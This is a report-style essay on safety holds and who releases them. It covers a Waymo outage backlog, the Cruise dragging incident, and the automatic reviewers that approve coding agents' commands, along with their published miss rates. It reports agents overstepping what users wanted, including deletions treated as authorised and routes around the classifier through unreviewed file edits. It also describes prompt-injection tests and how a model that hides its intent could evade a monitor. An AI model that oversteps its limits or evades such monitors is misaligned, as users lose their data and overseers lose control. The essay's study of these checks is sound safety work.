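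On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers. Videos showed Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation spiked and created a backlog, and the late replies added to the congestion. Waymo told the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports.

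A backlog like this can form even if every answer is correct. Suppose 20 workers each spend 30 seconds on a request, so that together they answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. A car that sends its request after a quarter of an hour has 300 others ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. (These numbers are invented.)

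A company that staffs for ordinary days will have too few people when one cause produces many holds at once. A chemical site would have the same problem if one supervisor was responsible for fifty reactors and a drop in cooling-water pressure made all fifty safety agents hold their feeds.

More staff would not have solved everything. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and a car that has lost its connection has no one to release it, however many people are on duty. Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. An analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that somebody may then have to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

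An unanswered hold at the reactor makes one batch late, but on a street it delays everyone behind the car, possibly including an ambulance, and the disruption grows as more cars stop. Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. If the cars then need fewer confirmations, the software will make some of the releases that people made before, and those crossings will have one fewer check.

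Companies also sell such channels to industry. XMPro's *Agentic Compliance and Safety Officer Agent (Standards Guardian)* advertises an agent that can veto dangerous maintenance work, with a record of any exception that a person approves. The advertisement calls the veto "not unilateral" in one place and "unilateral" in another, so a buyer would have to ask who can release a hold. It shows that such products exist but doesn't show that they prevent accidents.

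### When the agent chooses how to stop

Waymo's cars stayed stopped until somebody answered. A robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, did more harm by moving again after it stopped.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car set off with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

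The Cruise car's software correctly stopped the car after the collision, then released it seconds later to pull over. Pulling over usually makes a collision scene safer, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. Here the decision to pull over depended on the software's inference about what the car had hit, and no person checked that inference before the car moved again. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash.

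A Cruise car had done something similar in 2022, when it pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Perez classifies this as a system resisting a stop, but Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to wait. Both descriptions can be true, because an officer who stops a car expects to decide when it leaves, even if the car has a safety reason to move.

At the batch reactor, a safety agent that holds a feed increase leaves the equipment as it was. An agent that could also empty the vessel into a dump tank would need to check whether anyone was working on the tank, which the instruments it uses to judge cooling would not show. Engineers should therefore approve an agent's power to stop separately from the actions it may take after a stop.

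### Software that releases a coding agent's commands

Two companies have published error rates for automatic release in coding agents, which are language-model programs that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. These agents can delete files or send private data to the wrong place, so early versions asked the user to approve each risky command.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area with limited access to files and networks. A command that needs to leave the sandbox is held until someone releases it, and since April 2026 a second agent has been able to do so. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713. After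 the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has a similar auto mode. File reading and edits inside the project go ahead without review, and a classifier model decides whether to allow or block the remaining commands. After it blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in one session, the user decides instead. If no user is present, the software ends the run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that a project's own settings file cannot switch the checks off. A session that opens such a file starts with manual approval instead.

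#### The case for automatic release

The first argument against manual approval is speed. Trębacz and colleagues point out that somebody who runs a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to authorise a routine web request. The second argument is staffing, since Anthropic estimates that manual approval requires each user to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

Both companies also argue that users who tire of prompts do not review them carefully and may switch them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. It also found that 62 per cent of users had at some time bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Factory workers bypass machine guards for similar reasons. By this argument, an automatic reviewer should be compared with a tired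 user or with no check at all.

The last argument for automated agents is consistency. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

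The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers on a real project. The results also cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

Anthropic reports a similar difference in ordinary use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But this was not a randomised trial, and people who used auto mode may have been doing different work.

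#### Published error rates

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives earlier results from the company's own staff, including 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with a set it had not.

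*Measuring the Permission Gate* is the only independent test among these results. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits, such as how much the agent should delete, were not.

| Test | Dangerous actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from its own staff's sessions | 17 per cent of 52 | 0.4 per cent of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7 per cent of 1,000 | Not measured |
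| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 11 per cent of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Apollo Research, artificial attacks, after improvements | 7 per cent | Not measured |
| OpenAI, artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7 per cent | 0.9 per cent of requests that users had approved |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ambiguous tasks | 81 per cent | 32 per cent of those the classifier examined |

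The rates differ so much mainly because the tests contain different dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes its 81 per cent to a different workload and says it does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. Its tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and careful people might have misjudged some of them too. Anthropic's 17 per cent amounts to about nine missed actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. OpenAI's 0.9 per cent only approximates the rate of false holds, because users may have approved some requests they should have refused.

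Trajectory Labs tried to hijack coding agents through instructions hidden in what the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automatic reviewer. The comparison needs care, both because Anthropic commissioned it and because auto mode's reviewer can explain hardly any of the difference. Without a reviewer, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models. OpenAI's reviewer made more difference, as 19 per cent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it.

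Anthropic's results also provide a check on the earlier arithmetic for the senior reviewer. The quick first stage of its classifier, told to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5 per cent of safe actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviewed only the stopped actions and could release them. After both stages, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of safe actions and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones. The second stage must therefore have released about 95 per cent of the safe actions it reviewed and 11 per cent of the dangerous ones, close to the 90 and 10 per cent assumed for the reactor's reviewer.

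Again, whether those releases are worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. According to Anthropic, a false hold usually leads to one more attempt, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. Where a mistake could destroy a company's database, keeping the first stage's decisions would be worth the extra attempt.

#### The case against

The developers state some of the strongest objections. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating automatic review as a guarantee of security. It also offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. Anthropic concedes that automatic review is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully check every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes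 changes to working infrastructure themselves.

Perez objects to relying on evidence from the system being judged. In the policy for its most capable models, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and may also be good at obscuring evidence, so it calls for very high standards of evidence. Perez replies that a high standard is a poor defence against a system that can obscure the evidence. His argument concerns decisions about whole models, but it also applies to the release of a single action if the reviewer knows only what the agent proposing it has reported.

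### Errors a reviewing agent can add

A reviewing agent can recognise a danger and still accept a bad reason for letting it through. Anthropic found this in most of the missed actions it examined. For example, the classifier correctly identified a deletion but treated an earlier remark by the user as permission for it. A request to tidy up work does not authorise the agent to erase the work's history. Human supervisors make the same mistake when they let an action through because somebody tells them the manager already knows.

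According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's reviewing agent may approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. OpenAI's testers found that the agent sometimes approved commands it should have referred to the user. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees.

Anthropic's main defence is to withhold the proposing agent's explanations from the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the commands. When the company added the explanations and the output of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on the test of agents going too far. This result is compatible with the evidence in favour of stated reasons, because a shift supervisor who reads "discharge pressure 3.2 bar at the pump" can go and look at the gauge. The classifier cannot check an explanation this way, so a persuasive one can only mislead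 it or repeat information it already has.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design in which software first runs a command in a sandbox and reports what changed to a reviewer. In one test, a deployment tool did what the user had asked but also replaced a source file with a comment. In another, a database update also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands, and a reviewer that saw the report blocked them. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. These two cases were chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't establish how often it helps. A trial run is also harder to arrange for a command that acts on physical equipment, such as one that opens a valve.

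#### Shared blind spots

A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent whose work it reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI each use one of their own models to review another, and models from one company may have learned from similar data. There is little direct evidence on these products. *AI to AI code reviews* (2026), a blog's summary of a study of code reviews, suggests that a reviewer from the same product raises fewer comments than one from a competitor. This could be because the reviewer missed faults or because there was less to criticise.

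Two models can agree and both be wrong, even when they come from different companies. Perez used one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI to classify incidents. He examined 24 cases on which they agreed and corrected five. He had deliberately picked difficult cases, so this rate does not apply to the rest.

People can also miss the same dangers as the software. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of them. If their refusals had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring both auto mode and a tester to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

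Some dangerous actions never reach the classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, 37 per cent of the actions that changed anything were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. The agents often turned to such edits when the usual command was unavailable. The classifier also missed 70 per cent of the dangerous actions it did examine, so sending it these edits would have helped only a little. The batch reactor would have an equivalent gap if an agent were barred from raising the feed rate but allowed to edit the recipe from which the controller reads it.

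#### The person behind the reviewer

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness, but the falling refusal rate in the tester study suggests that long runs of prompts wear people down. Users are more selective about the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, rejecting 39 per cent of them. Plans come up less often and contain more to judge.

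Automatic review should reduce this kind of habituation by prompting users less often, but it may create another kind. A user who is prompted three times in 10,000 actions may stop watching the agent and have to judge an unfamiliar command without knowing what led to it. Neither company, in describing its reviewer, reports how well people decide the few cases that still reach them. Companies could measure this by occasionally sending users harmless test cases, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

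### How often people stop AI systems

Coding agents at least come with a way to refuse an action. In about 80 per cent of the AI incidents that Perez counted, nobody stopped the system. He took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, and left out those in which AI was incidental. In the October 2026 version of his study, he did not count a company as having stopped the system if it withdrew its product only after the harm was complete.

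Built-in technical stops were the rarest kind.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or another private institution withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical stop acted inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For systems that act by themselves over several steps, such as driverless cars and software agents, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Those systems are closest to the reactor's control software, and a better rule about who may stop them would often be no use without the technology to do it.

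These results depend on classifications that often differed between the two models. The classifications matched in 80 per cent of incidents on whether and how the system had stopped, but in only 60 per cent on what stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved the differences using rules he had set beforehand. One rule counted harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as faked images, as gaps in the law. A reader who thinks nobody can reliably screen such images in advance would classify many of the 506 cases as technical rather than legal.

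### What law and official guidance require

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop provisions in seven. Of those seven, only those of the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping a system while it runs. None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

In June 2026, a US government export-control directive barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier to block a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, although no AI law had made this repair a condition of release.

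Perez proposes that an emergency order to stop an AI system should state its reasons, set the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that the order is necessary. Expiry would protect companies from a stop that nobody remembers to lift. But if the agency missed the deadline, the order would lapse even if the system were still dangerous. For that reason, the reactor's hold lasts until a condition is met and has no expiry date.

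#### The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state, which the Act does not define. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, and must tell the provider and the authorities. Perez points out that no public authority may press the Article 14 button, and that nobody has to confirm the system has stopped.

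These duties do not yet apply. A law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 20 January 2027, is more definite about restarting. Releasing an emergency stop device must only permit a restart, not cause one, much like the manual reset in EN ISO 13849-1. The regulation also covers safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. An outside body must assess them before sale, and the machine must be able to record data on their safety decisions. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. These provisions do not specify who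 may release a hold that a learning component has raised.

#### Functional-safety standards and CISA's guidance

Functional-safety standards have been cautious about AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, advised against using AI to correct faults in safety software at any integrity level above the lowest. In 2024 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. One design it covers is an AI function supervised by a conventional one, as in Simplex. A technical report contains no requirements, so a plant cannot claim to comply with it. The two organisations have been working on a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

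The most direct official advice for plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with agencies from six other countries on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance warns that AI can introduce ways around a plant's safety processes, and that a model of the process can drift from the real plant over time. It advises operators to keep people in charge of the AI, plan for its failure, and not let language models make safety decisions.

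The guidance is not binding. A plant that followed it could let a language model propose the feed increase at the batch reactor and let fixed rules hold the increase, but a person would still have to decide whether to release it.
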